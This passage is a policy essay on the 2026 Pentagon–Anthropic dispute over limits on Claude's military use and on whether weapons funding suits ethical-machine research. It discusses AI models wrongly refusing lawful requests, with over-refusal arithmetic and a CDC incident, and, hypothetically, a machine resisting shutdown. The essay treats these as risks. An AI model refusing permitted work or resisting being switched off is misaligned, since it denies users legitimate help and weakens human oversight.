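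Restricting the model to lawful uses didn't resolve the surveillance objection, because some mass surveillance may be legal. Suppose an agency may legally buy phone-location records from a data broker. A few analysts could use them to trace a few suspects, but a model could combine them with other records to build a file on everyone in a city. If no law forbids this, a contract for all lawful uses permits it. The Pentagon answered that Congress and the courts should close any such gap, but Anthropic wasn't willing to supply the model in the meantime.

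In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that requires "any lawful use" language in every contract through which the Pentagon buys AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the language. If the company refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

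At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred companies that do business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. On 3 March he signed formal determinations under two laws. Within days, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from its systems within 180 days.

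The negotiations hadn't quite ended. On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, sent Amodei revised contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Michael had also written the four-page memo that justified the designation.

### The case on each side

The Pentagon holds that decisions about lawful military operations belong to the president and the officials he appoints, and that a supplier that forbids some of those operations takes over part of their authority without answering to voters. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, made this argument in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, saying that if the military builds Claude into its sensitive systems, it needs full access.

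The Pentagon also had practical worries. Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He said that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in a meeting on 4 December that it would have to call them for permission if it needed an exception to one of the limits. This offered some flexibility, but an officer in the middle of an attack would have good reason to dislike it. Michael also reported that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Media reports that Anthropic submitted to the court identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

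Limits on Claude's use could also affect systems that Anthropic had no contract to supply, because other contractors sold the Pentagon products that included Claude. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from a think tank that supports the Pentagon, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objected to a supplier of critical technology reserving control over lawful military uses, because commanders then couldn't be sure what the technology would do.

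A Pentagon spokesman denied any interest in mass surveillance or in weapons without human involvement, according to WFMD, a Maryland radio station. If that is true, the limits would have barred little that the Pentagon wanted to do, and it objected on principle. It may also have feared arguments over definitions. An operator reading a contract that bans "lethal autonomous warfare" can't tell whether the ban covers a drone that chooses its own target after a person has approved the area.

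Anthropic agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. It claimed a narrower right to refuse to sell a product for purposes it considered unsafe or wrong, and it repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The history also supported its position, since the Pentagon had used Claude under both limits from the start, praised its performance and recorded no supply-chain risk before March. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the use of its tools in the operation Michael mentioned.

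The fear that Anthropic would switch Claude off had no technical basis. Anthropic gave the court evidence, which the government didn't rebut, that it can't access, alter or shut down a model after deployment. The possibility that a later version would refuse something important was harder to dismiss.

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws, one of which allows only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, to review designations made under it. Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, but the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September.

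| Question | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Who can create the risk? | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does motive matter? | Yes | No |
| Did Hegseth consider milder measures? | Nothing in the record showed it | He could reasonably choose a clean break |
| Did Anthropic need a hearing first? | Yes | No, a later one was enough |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |

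Section 3252 covers the risk that an adversary may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. Congress passed it in 2010 out of concern about attacks through the global technology market, and the Pentagon's instructions applied it to foreign intelligence services, terrorists and other hostile groups. Lin held that a company that openly enforces its contract terms doesn't fit that description. The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining claim was that it couldn't trust Anthropic.

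Lin traced the distrust to Anthropic's public statements. Michael had written that the risk grew when the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press, and Hegseth's post attacked its "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". But private talks stayed polite and continued after the designation. Lin concluded that Hegseth and Trump wanted to make an example of a critic, which the First Amendment forbids.

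She also found that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first, since it could easily have corrected the mistake about remote access. Her ruling covered the designation, the government-wide ban, and the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic. It didn't require the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic.

The D.C. Circuit considered only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, under a 2018 law with a broader definition. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, said the court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law.

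The two rulings are harder to reconcile on free speech. Katsas agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy but found that the Pentagon acted because the company rejected a term the Pentagon considered essential. Hegseth's threat on February 24 partly supports this finding, because he made the designation conditional on Anthropic refusing the term. But Amodei had by then discussed the dispute publicly in an essay and an interview, and Michael's memo lists hostile publicity among the reasons for the designation. Anthropic's refusal and its public statement came in the same document, so it is difficult to say how the Pentagon would have responded to a private refusal.

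The majority treated most procedural failings as harmless, reasoning that an earlier hearing would not have changed Hegseth's mind. The Pentagon had sent its supporting material on 19 March, Anthropic had replied, and Hegseth had refused to reconsider on 3 June. Lin thought the hearing mattered because the original reasons included a factual error.

### How a trained refusal became a supply risk

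The 2018 law covers the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its function.

1. To "manipulate" something can simply mean to arrange, operate or control it, so the word doesn't require a bad motive.
2. Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to refuse certain tasks.
3. A model that refuses a task denies the user one of its functions.
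4. Anthropic's training is therefore manipulation in the law's sense, however good its intentions. In Katsas's words, the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

RedState reports that Katsas called the manipulation a "certainty", not just a risk. Anthropic had said it had no kill switch, but Katsas replied that the company shapes every new version through training and that the Pentagon can't use AI systems "trapped in amber". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) also quotes him on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail.

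Judge Karen Henderson argued in dissent that "manipulate" should refer to subversive and deceptive acts, because it appears in a list with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She did not think Congress meant to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" on a product's use. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

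Katsas's practical concern is reasonable. The Pentagon tests each new Claude model before deployment, as Lin emphasised, but ordinary testing can miss rare failures. If a new version of a model wrongly refused one in 10,000 requests for help planning medical evacuations, testers who tried 1,000 such requests would have about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no refusals.

But this concern applies to every developer. All the leading companies train their models to refuse some requests, and a wrong refusal is just as dangerous in a model whose maker has accepted all lawful uses. The two limits in dispute were also contract terms. If Anthropic had deleted both on 27 February, the Pentagon would have had the same model with the same refusals.

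A defender of the ruling could reply that the clauses are evidence of how Anthropic will train its future models. A company that considers autonomous warfare unacceptable may well train the next Claude to refuse to take part in it. The government made a stronger version of this argument to Lin, warning that Anthropic could secretly change a model in advance, whatever its contract allowed. She pointed out that, if so, accepting the Pentagon's terms wouldn't have removed the risk.

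In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and Lin found no sign of malice or carelessness. The D.C. Circuit nonetheless counted past refusals in the Pentagon's favour, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

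The defense secretary must still find, before excluding a developer, that exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The ruling doesn't make every safeguard illegal or require the Pentagon to exclude every developer that trains its models to refuse requests. But if ordinary safety training meets the definition of manipulation, and judges defer to the secretary on the other requirements, a developer's protection depends largely on whether the secretary objects to its safeguards.

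### The rehearing petition and the government's reply

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argues that the majority gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The company also argues that the Pentagon skipped the notice Congress required, that the ruling conflicts with earlier due process decisions, and that the majority ignored direct evidence of retaliation.

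The administration opposed the petition on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question broad enough to need the full court (Foretek, 2026, in Law360). This is hard to reconcile with what the same three judges wrote on 8 April, when they refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. They said the petition raised "novel and difficult questions", including what counts as a supply-chain risk under this law (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026, a legal blog).

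Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full D.C. Circuit to take the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample. The petition was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

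Michael repeated his position on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, telling CNBC that the company was "definitely" a supply-chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reproduces his explanation that Anthropic forbids battlefield management and weapons development, while the Pentagon's suppliers are largely weapons developers. But in RedState's account of the terms, Anthropic allowed weapons development. Michael may have been referring to an older or commercial policy.

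The government's own conduct makes the security argument less convincing. The Pentagon used Claude to support operations in the war with Iran after the talks had collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity capabilities, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it. An agency can worry about a supplier it depends on, and heavy dependence would make a sudden refusal worse. But it is strange for the government to seek a more powerful model from Anthropic if it fears the company might sabotage the old one.

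### What other developers accepted

Hegseth told Amodei in February that the Pentagon had many other vendors, that none of them had raised Anthropic's concerns, and that none would hold a veto. His January policy applies to every contract for AI services, so a developer that has signed one since then has presumably accepted the lawful-use term in some form.

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei wrote that the "safety layer" in that agreement was "safety theater". He had just lost the customer to a competitor, so his verdict is poor evidence of how well OpenAI's safeguards work. The disagreement points to another way of setting limits, in which the contract permits every lawful use and the developer relies on technical measures to prevent harm.

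This arrangement has an advantage over Anthropic's because a technical safeguard can work even if the developer doesn't know what the military is doing, while a contract clause helps only if the military obeys it. On the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, though, a safety layer that blocks a lawful request is also manipulation. OpenAI is safe as long as the Pentagon accepts the layer. Henderson warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between agreeing to the secretary's demands and risking a designation.

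Some employees of the rival companies OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did a group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers.

### What this means for research awards

Neither court ruled on a research grant. Both laws concern procurement, and Hegseth's lawful-use policy covers contracts for AI services. If the Pentagon gives a university a grant to study how models deceive people, it isn't buying a service, so the policy as written doesn't apply.

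DARPA's model research agreement already gives the government broad rights to use the results, so a research team that objects to a military use has to refuse before it signs. Anthropic, by contrast, could refuse the Pentagon's terms and keep its product.

The designation may still affect which models funded researchers can use. The chief information officer barred contractors from using Anthropic's products in Pentagon work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. A safety team working under a Pentagon contract might therefore have to test its methods on other companies' models, even if Claude were the most useful one to study. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that government lawyers told Lin's court the designation under section 3252 wouldn't stop a contractor from using Claude as a general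 tool to write software. But Lin later set that designation aside, and the assurance doesn't automatically apply to the surviving one. Grantees' position is less certain than contractors', and they would be wise to ask their grants officer.

The Pentagon funds research through AI Forge on limits that it can set itself, but it treated the limits that Anthropic set as a threat.

The dispute is weaker evidence about how the Pentagon treats unwelcome findings, because no researcher in either case lost an award over a result. Still, Amodei based his safety judgement that Claude wasn't ready for autonomous warfare on Anthropic's own training and testing, and the under secretary who runs Pentagon research cited the company's public statements as a reason to distrust the company. In a brief to Lin's court, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that such treatment would discourage professional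 debate about the technology's risks. Anthropic, which went public in November at a value of almost $2 trillion, could afford to fight, but a university laboratory that depends on the Pentagon for its next award could not take the same risk.

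## Is weapons funding compatible with building ethical machines?

In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon insisted that a supplier can't decide which lawful operations its model will support. A machine that reasons about ethics might one day make such decisions itself, and some people doubt that anyone could build one with weapons funding. Other critics worry more about the researchers, who may share responsibility for what the military does if they take its money. There is also an argument that careful researchers should take it. People often confuse these arguments, but someone can accept any one of them and reject the other two.

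### The argument from obedience

1. A machine that reasons about ethics must be able to refuse an order it judges to be wrong.
2. A sponsor of weapons needs machines that comply.
3. The sponsor's need decides what researchers build.
4. So weapons money won't produce machines that reason about ethics.

Some ability to refuse seems essential, because a machine's ethical reasoning is useless if it concludes that an attack would be murder and then carries it out. But refusal comes in degrees. A drone could decline to fire, report why and wait for a person to decide. It could keep declining whatever anyone told it, or it could work against its operator, for instance by blocking an attempt to switch it off. Ethical reasoning doesn't require a machine to resist being switched off. Many safety researchers would consider such resistance dangerous even in a machine with good values, because nobody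 can yet verify that its values are good. A drone that only declines to fire threatens military control less than the word "refuse" suggests, because its commander can still use another weapon.

Armies don't require complete compliance from soldiers, so the claim that a military needs compliance is too simple. Under US military law, obeying an order is no defence if the soldier knew it was unlawful or if a person of ordinary sense would have known. The treaty that created the International Criminal Court, which the United States hasn't joined, also rejects this defence when the order was "manifestly unlawful". In 1971 a US court-martial convicted Lieutenant William Calley of murdering villagers at My Lai in Vietnam, although he claimed he had been following orders. A military sponsor therefore has a legal reason to want a machine that won't shoot prisoners, and such a machine might refuse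 more reliably than a frightened soldier whose whole platoon is obeying.

A soldier's duty to refuse orders covers only the clearest crimes. A soldier generally has to obey an order that is lawful but cruel, and a machine built to the same standard would obey it too. A machine with ethical judgement of its own would sometimes refuse a lawful order, so on this point there is a real conflict with the sponsor.

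Mistaken refusals make the conflict worse. Suppose a machine receives 1,000 orders, two of them manifestly unlawful, and refuses 95 per cent of unlawful orders and 1 per cent of lawful ones. It will refuse about ten lawful orders and two unlawful ones, so about five out of six refusals will be mistakes. Commanders who notice this will want an override, which would also help the rare commander who means to commit a crime. One compromise is to send each refusal to a second officer outside the attacking unit, which would delay about twelve of the 1,000 orders. An army could adopt that rule without giving up any authority to a supplier. The Army has already paid for something similar, the ethical governor, which required a second person's key before anyone could remove its laws-of-war rules.

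The claim that the sponsor's need decides what researchers build is mostly true of products. On 5 November 2026 the Dutch defence ministry launched an institute for defence technology that will work with companies and research institutions. Rijksoverheid's *Nieuw instituut moet innovatie versnellen* (2026), the government's announcement, describes the ministry's wishes as guiding that work. One of the first tasks is to protect the North Sea around the clock, using anything from new sensors to autonomous patrol systems. According to IO+'s *Regionale hubs nu Defensie ook buiten vaste leveranciers zoekt* (2026), the institute will visit universities to see what researchers are already working on, and there is money to buy the inventions that succeed. A team hoping for such an order is unlikely to offer a patrol boat designed to question its instructions.

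Many grants don't require a product, though. The Dutch ministry also has a fund that gives universities 15 to 20 million euros a year for research that is still far from practical use. Geert-Jan van Houtum, a dean at Eindhoven University of Technology, expects researchers to propose some of the projects themselves. He says in *TU/e strengthens ties with Defense*, an article on the university's news site Cursor, that universities are better placed than the ministry to formulate fundamental questions. The US Navy's moral-competence project also led to no product, and its leader studied when a robot should reject a command.

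The conclusion is therefore too broad. Military money can pay for research on how a machine might refuse orders, and quite possibly for a weapon that refuses manifestly unlawful ones, but it is unlikely to pay for one that refuses lawful orders on moral grounds.

### Kuipers and the argument from complicity

Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist who has worked at the University of Texas and the University of Michigan, refuses military money for any purpose and explains why in the essay "Why don't I take military funding?". Early in his career he studied cognitive maps, the mental pictures people use to find their way around. According to the online biography *Benjamin Kuipers*, he discovered during a year of postdoctoral research funded by DARPA that interest in this work came mainly from military agencies that wanted intelligent cruise missiles. He decided he didn't want his life's work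 to contribute to war.

Kuipers accepts that military agencies fund some "virtuous research", according to Trinity News, a student newspaper in Dublin. He refuses funding for that research too because he regards his refusal as a testimony, which "has to be clear and visible to be useful".

His reasons suggest an argument with four steps, although he may not have set it out in this form.

1. It is wrong to contribute knowingly to war.
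2. A military sponsor pays for research because it expects the results to help it fight.
3. So a researcher who takes the money knowingly contributes to war.
4. A public refusal can persuade others, but only if it has no exceptions.

The last step explains why Kuipers turns down harmless projects. Without it, the argument would cover only research with a foreseeable military use.

### Legitimate defence

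Anyone who isn't a pacifist will question whether contributing to war is always wrong. If a country may defend itself against an invasion, other people may presumably help it. Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher, once held what she calls a "knee-jerk pacifist purism". In her blog essay *Why I took military funding* (2016), she describes how she changed her mind and argues that peace lasts when possible attackers expect to lose more from a war than they would gain.

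 On that view, research that strengthens a country's defences can help to prevent a war.

Many researchers in the Netherlands seem to agree. Susan Hommerson, who studied the options for Eindhoven's board, told Cursor that at least a hundred senior researchers there were willing to work with the ministry. Van Houtum dates the sharp rise in willingness to the year after NATO's secretary-general, Mark Rutte, warned of approaching danger in late 2024. Graham Hagen-Peter takes the opposite view of rearmament's effects, arguing in *Oppose the militarisation of VU*, an opinion piece about the Vrije Universiteit (VU) in Amsterdam, that joining a military build-up amplifies the tensions it is supposed to guard against. Either view could be right, depending on the country and its adversary.

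Even researchers who accept legitimate defence can't choose the war in which their work is used. Software that helps to protect Rotterdam today could support an unjustified invasion in ten years. It's also hard to restrict research to defensive technology. Frank Bosch, an adviser at the Dutch defence ministry, pointed out to Cursor that radar identifies incoming targets but is just as necessary for an attack. He advised universities to avoid the distinction between defensive and offensive technology.

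Eindhoven's decisions suggest that it judges a military partner by its conduct. In June 2025 the university said that unrestrained cooperation with Israeli partners, especially those close to the defence sector, "leads to moral complicity", according to DutchNews.nl (2025). In the same year it was exploring closer ties with the Dutch ministry. These positions are consistent if complicity depends on what an armed force does, but they are harder to apply. Omroep Brabant's *TU/e zegt geen banden te hebben met Israëlische defensie-industrie* reports that Eindhoven froze its cooperation with the Technion, an Israeli university, and joined a new project with it eight days later. Eindhoven replied that it had vetted the project beforehand, but conceded that nobody can completely rule out a later military use for much technical knowledge.

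### The distance between research and use

Bryson tells a story that challenges the view that basic research contributes nothing meaningful to war, which a researcher might hold even while accepting that military sponsors expect to benefit. In 2008 she was considering an Air Force grant to study cultural variation, and an acquaintance asked how she could do work that might affect where a bomb falls. Bryson answered that she already put her AI code online for anyone to use. The acquaintance shouted that this was why she herself studied the evolution of language, which "can't be used for anything good or bad". But Bryson's proposal to the Air Force drew on her own research into the evolution of language.

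The story is also a problem for researchers who refuse the money. If anyone can use published work, refusing a grant doesn't keep the work out of weapons. Geraint Rees of University College London makes this point in *Defence Research in European Universities* (2026), a paper for a network of European research universities. Rees asks whether a university that takes civilian money for AI safety research but declines identical work for a defence agency is keeping a principled distance or making "symbolic gestures".

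I would be a mistake, though, to treat all research as equally distant from use.

Missile designers took an interest in Kuipers's study of how people find their way while he was still a postdoctoral researcher. Illah Nourbakhsh, a roboticist who takes no military money, also saw a military use for the rescue robot that DARPA's project aimed to build. If a robot can drive a car, climb a ladder and operate a jackhammer, he told KCUR (2014), then "that robot can manipulate an AK-47".

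A researcher's responsibility for a harmful use probably grows as the use becomes easier to foresee, as the researcher adapts the work to it, and as fewer steps remain before deployment. A mathematician whose theorem is used in a missile decades later bears very little responsibility, while someone who tunes a network on the sponsor's drone footage bears much more. Because responsibility varies by degree, complicity by itself supports caution in proportion to the risk. Kuipers needs his point about testimony to justify complete refusal.

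### Someone else will take the money

The philosopher Bernard Williams invented a well-known case about weapons work in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist with a family, opposes chemical and biological weapons. A colleague offers him a job in a laboratory that develops them, and adds that if George declines, the job will go to a man who will pursue the research more zealously. If only consequences matter, George should apparently take the job. Williams thought this answer ignored the importance of George's relation to his own actions and convictions.

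Ordinary ideas of responsibility support Williams to some extent. A getaway driver is still guilty even if the robbers could have hired someone else. Replaceability does reduce the good a refusal does, but rarely to zero. If there is a 90 per cent chance that an equally good team will take an award that a researcher declines, her refusal has a 10 per cent chance of stopping the work, and ten such refusals would stop one project on average. A refusal is more likely to stop the work in a small specialty, where the sponsor may have only two or three qualified teams to choose from.

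Researchers can also refuse military work collectively. In 2018 dozens of AI and robotics experts announced a boycott of KAIST, a leading South Korean university, over a joint research centre with the arms business of the conglomerate Hanwha (Meyer, 2018, *AI Experts Threaten to Boycott a University*). They wouldn't work with anyone at KAIST, so the university stood to lose far more than one project. Discover's *Boycott Threat Terminated 'Killer Robot' Project* credits the threat with ending the work, at least in its headline. Hanwha could still look for other engineers, so the technology may have been developed anyway. A boycott also works better against a university, which needs collaborators, than against an arms company.

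Kuipers's testimony carries the same message even if another researcher takes the money. It is hard to tell how many people he has persuaded. His career shows that an AI researcher can succeed without military funding, since he chaired a large department and became a fellow of the field's main American society. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *Benjamin Kuipers*, his research now includes ethics as a basic kind of knowledge for robots, so work on ethical machines doesn't have to depend on military sponsors.

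### The argument for taking the money

Those who favour taking the money also assume that armed forces will get AI weapons whatever careful researchers do. They argue that careful researchers would make the weapons less harmful and can do so without losing their independence. Rees calls a position of this kind "critical engagement". Its supporters regard abstaining as a form of complicity because it leaves the work to people who may care less.

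A researcher can't excuse her work on a weapon by claiming that it makes no difference and also claim that it makes the weapon safer. She can make the narrower claim that any competent team could make the weapon work but few would take the trouble to protect civilians. This might be true, but to rely on it, she has to know who else would get the award. If the next applicant is just as careful, she loses both her reason to take the money and her reason to refuse it.

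Refusals can delay a particular weapon, and a delay can matter if governments are negotiating limits or testers need more time. The fact that some country will build something similar doesn't mean that a particular system is inevitable.

Whether careful research reduces wartime harm depends on the kind of research. Bryson thought American planners had made mistakes in Afghanistan and Iraq between 2001 and 2004 because they misunderstood cultural differences, and that better knowledge might have saved many lives. She took the Air Force money partly for this reason. But she had earlier taken a job in England largely to avoid research on battlefield robots, because she doubted that removing people from warfare made the world safer.

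Ronald Arkin's hope that robots could behave better than soldiers has met similar doubts. Scientific American's *Should Scientists and Engineers Resist Taking Military Money?* reports that Peter W. Singer, a political scientist who writes about military robots, worried that they would inevitably make poor decisions in the confusion of combat. He also asked who would be held responsible for a robot's war crime.

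A safer weapon can cause more total harm if an army uses it more often. Suppose each attack by a human crew kills one civilian on average, and a new system halves that. If the army goes from 100 attacks to 300 because they now seem cheap and less deadly to civilians, civilian deaths rise from 100 to 150. Nobody knows in advance how much the number of attacks will change, and the researcher who built the system won't decide it.

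### Capture and respectability

The claim that researchers can keep their independence is probably the weakest part of the case for accepting military funding. Capture occurs when a sponsor's priorities gradually replace the researchers' own. Rees describes how this can happen through a series of changes that each look minor but make it harder to leave. A university builds secure facilities and hires staff with clearances, who then have an interest in the next award. A grant for cybersecurity leads to one with slightly more emphasis on defence, then another.

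Some sponsors are open about wanting to redirect universities. The British defence ministry recently chose 35 universities for a new alliance. RUSI's *Can the Defence Universities Alliance Deliver Without Compromise?* quotes the ministry as saying the alliance will "reorientate academia towards Defence and National Security". In *What happens when universities partner with weapons labs?*, the historian Joy Rohde (2026) predicts that a computing facility shared by Kuipers's own University of Michigan and Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, will draw researchers and students towards questions about nuclear weapons. DARPA funding has steered research in a similar way before.

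Funders other than the military can also capture research. Wallach (2022), in *The techno-military-industrial-academic complex*, complains that technology money silences dissenters. Capture can also keep researchers from asking some questions. A reader of Utrecht University's news site doubted that a defence ministry would ever fund a study showing that it needed less money.

Careful researchers also lend their reputation to the sponsor. If a respected ethicist joins a weapons project, outsiders may assume that she has approved the weapon, even if the engineers ignored her advice. DARPA's ASIMOV programme planned an advisory group on ethics but gave it no power to reject a benchmark. Before joining such a group, a researcher could ask what would happen if its members objected. If the project would continue and the members couldn't publish their objection, the sponsor gains more from their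 presence than civilians do.

### Four hard cases

The three arguments differ in force from one project to another.

| Project | Obedience | Complicity | Case for taking the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted theory of moral reasoning | Little force | Weak, except as testimony | Weak |
| Robust perception | Indirect | Moderate | Strong |
| Ethics benchmark for weapons | Depends on what earns a high score | Moderate to strong | Strong, with a high risk of lending respectability |
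| Targeting software | Full force | Strong, unless the use is legitimate defence | Weak without control over the design |

In one hypothetical case, a philosopher and a logician get five years of unrestricted military funding to develop a theory of how an agent should weigh conflicting duties. They owe the sponsor only reports and can publish everything, even a description of a machine that refuses lawful orders. Some people would still object. Leinster (2020), in *The Lie of “It’s Just Math”*, recommends an article by a fellow mathematician, Jade Master, who urges colleagues to stop letting the military benefit from their work. The case for taking the money is also weak, because a theory this far from use won't protect a civilian soon, and a civilian funder could pay for it. The grant seems acceptable for anyone who doesn't share Kuipers's commitment to testimony, but the danger comes in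 year five, when the logician needs another award to stay employed.

In a robust perception project, a team teaches a recognition system to tell an ambulance from an army truck in fog. The system doesn't give or follow orders, but obedience still matters indirectly because a machine can't refuse to attack an ambulance it hasn't recognised. Better perception also helps hospitals and cars. An Eindhoven project on radio-frequency technology has a similar mix of uses, including MRI scanners, object detection in cars and military radar. The objection to perception research, as to other reliability research, is that it could help put a weapon into service. The perception project is easier to defend if its results are published openly and have a wide range of civilian users, and harder to defend if only the military uses them.

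**An ethics benchmark for weapons** is the most difficult of the four cases. It matters a great deal who does the work, because a bad benchmark could certify a dangerous weapon that a good one could keep out of service. The team isn't building a weapon, but it knows the project exists because of weapons. It should find out whether a weapon that refuses a manifestly unlawful order would gain or lose points, whether the team may publish a failing score, and whether a failing score would keep a weapon out of service. Under ASIMOV's terms, DARPA emphasised the commander's intent and kept control over publication, so participants had to rely partly on DARPA's goodwill. A researcher who gets poor answers to these questions would do better to criticise the benchmark from outside.

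The sponsor of targeting software specifies the product and needs it to comply, so the argument from obedience applies in full. The researcher also can't claim to be far removed from how the software is used. Legitimate defence is the best justification, and it is much stronger for software that shoots down incoming drones than for software that picks out people. The claim that a careful team will reduce harm is hard to sustain unless the team controls the design, and under DARPA's usual terms the team can't rule out particular government uses. Someone may reasonably decide to build such software for national defence, but it would be misleading to call the job research on ethical machines.

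### Three policies in the Dutch debate

Dutch universities have been arguing about how to respond to growing defence budgets. Joop's *Er is behoefte aan een wetenschappelijke kijk op vrede en oorlog*, an opinion column, cites figures from the newspaper de Volkskrant showing that the defence ministry's research and development spending will rise from 253.7 million euros in 2024 to 397 million in 2030, with 35 million going to universities. In Ad Valvas' *‘Universities should work for defence’*, Jos Benschop of the government's advisory council for science recommends more defence research, partly to offset the cuts universities faced.

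Hagen-Peter roughly estimates the universities' combined shortfall at 280 million euros a year, about eight times the 35 million in defence money. That money could rescue a department, but it is too little to rescue the university system.

By June 2026 the discussion had moved from whether to cooperate to how, according to Punt's *Kabinet wil kennis en innovatie voor de krijgsmacht* (2026). The universities' association has been negotiating a framework agreement with the ministry. A spokesperson told Erasmus Magazine (*Universities of Applied Sciences want to teach the army*) that the agreement would cover the conditions for cooperation but not the content, and that each university would decide whether to sign. The universities therefore still have to decide which research is morally acceptable, and they have three main options.

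One response is to refuse military funding. Hagen-Peter wants staff and students to oppose VU's planned defence centre outright. In Univers, a group of Tilburg researchers objects to ties with the "military-industrial complex", and in Erasmus Magazine's *Does the EUR community want to engage in defence research?* one Rotterdam academic links earlier university partnerships with the arms industry to war crimes. Refusal addresses the concern that taking the money contributes to war, and it doesn't depend on researchers staying independent of a sponsor. However, it doesn't stop the military from using published work, and it leaves legitimate defence to others.

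A university-wide refusal also binds colleagues who disagree. DUB's *'Collaboration with the Ministry of Defence could also be a lifeline'*, an opinion piece from Utrecht, calls categorical rejection morally inconsistent because those colleagues have academic freedom too. This is a fair objection to a ban, but it doesn't apply to a personal refusal like Kuipers's. German universities have tried bans in the form of "civil clauses" committing them to civilian research, and several have recently revisited or dropped theirs under political pressure, according to Rees.

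A policy of accepting military funding only for fundamental research answers the premise that the sponsor's need decides what researchers build, because the sponsor doesn't order a product. It also suits the way universities work. Hommerson says Eindhoven couldn't deliver a prototype in six months, and Filippo Santoni de Sio, a philosopher there, thinks research that has to stay secret probably doesn't belong at a university. His colleague Wybo Houkes says that if a university does a lot of military research close to deployment, an enemy could more easily claim that it is a military organisation and therefore a target.

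But "fundamental" describes the stage of research, not its purpose. Kuipers's cognitive maps were fundamental, and Widder and colleagues found that some Pentagon calls for basic research suggested battlefield uses. The policy also rules out some of the most useful safety work, because a team can't learn by studying theory how a real weapon fails.

Under **conditional acceptance**, a university judges each project on its purpose, partner and terms. This answers the premise that contributing to war is always wrong by separating uses the university can defend from those it can't. The conditions are also supposed to protect researchers' independence. In May 2026 the University of Amsterdam invited randomly selected students and staff to discuss the question. *University Collaboration with the Defence and Police Sector* (University of Amsterdam, 2026) reports that a majority thought avoiding the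 sector completely was undesirable, but even supporters wanted strict conditions. Some proposed assessing every outside partnership by default. Others preferred money from independent bodies such as the Dutch Research Council. Independent funding would do more to prevent capture by funders than an ethics review, but it wouldn't change how anyone used the results.

Eindhoven has tried a version of this policy. In 2025 it set up a temporary ethics committee under Santoni de Sio to advise against clearly offensive technology or ethically problematic aims. The committee can also suggest design changes that make a technology harder to adapt for offensive use. By November it had reviewed six projects and approved all six. They may all have been good projects, or researchers with doubtful ones may not have applied. The committee's advice isn't binding, so even a rejection might not stop the work.

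Conditional acceptance has the best chance of keeping harmful projects out while allowing research that protects civilians, but only if the university can enforce its conditions. Enforcement means reviewing a project again when its partner or purpose changes, publishing at least the number of rejections, and being able to withdraw. A department that needs defence money to pay its staff would find it hard to withdraw, and Santoni de Sio often hears colleagues cite budget cuts as a reason to take such money. Before the first award, the department could decide what would make it stop and set aside enough civilian funding to keep its doctoral students if it does.
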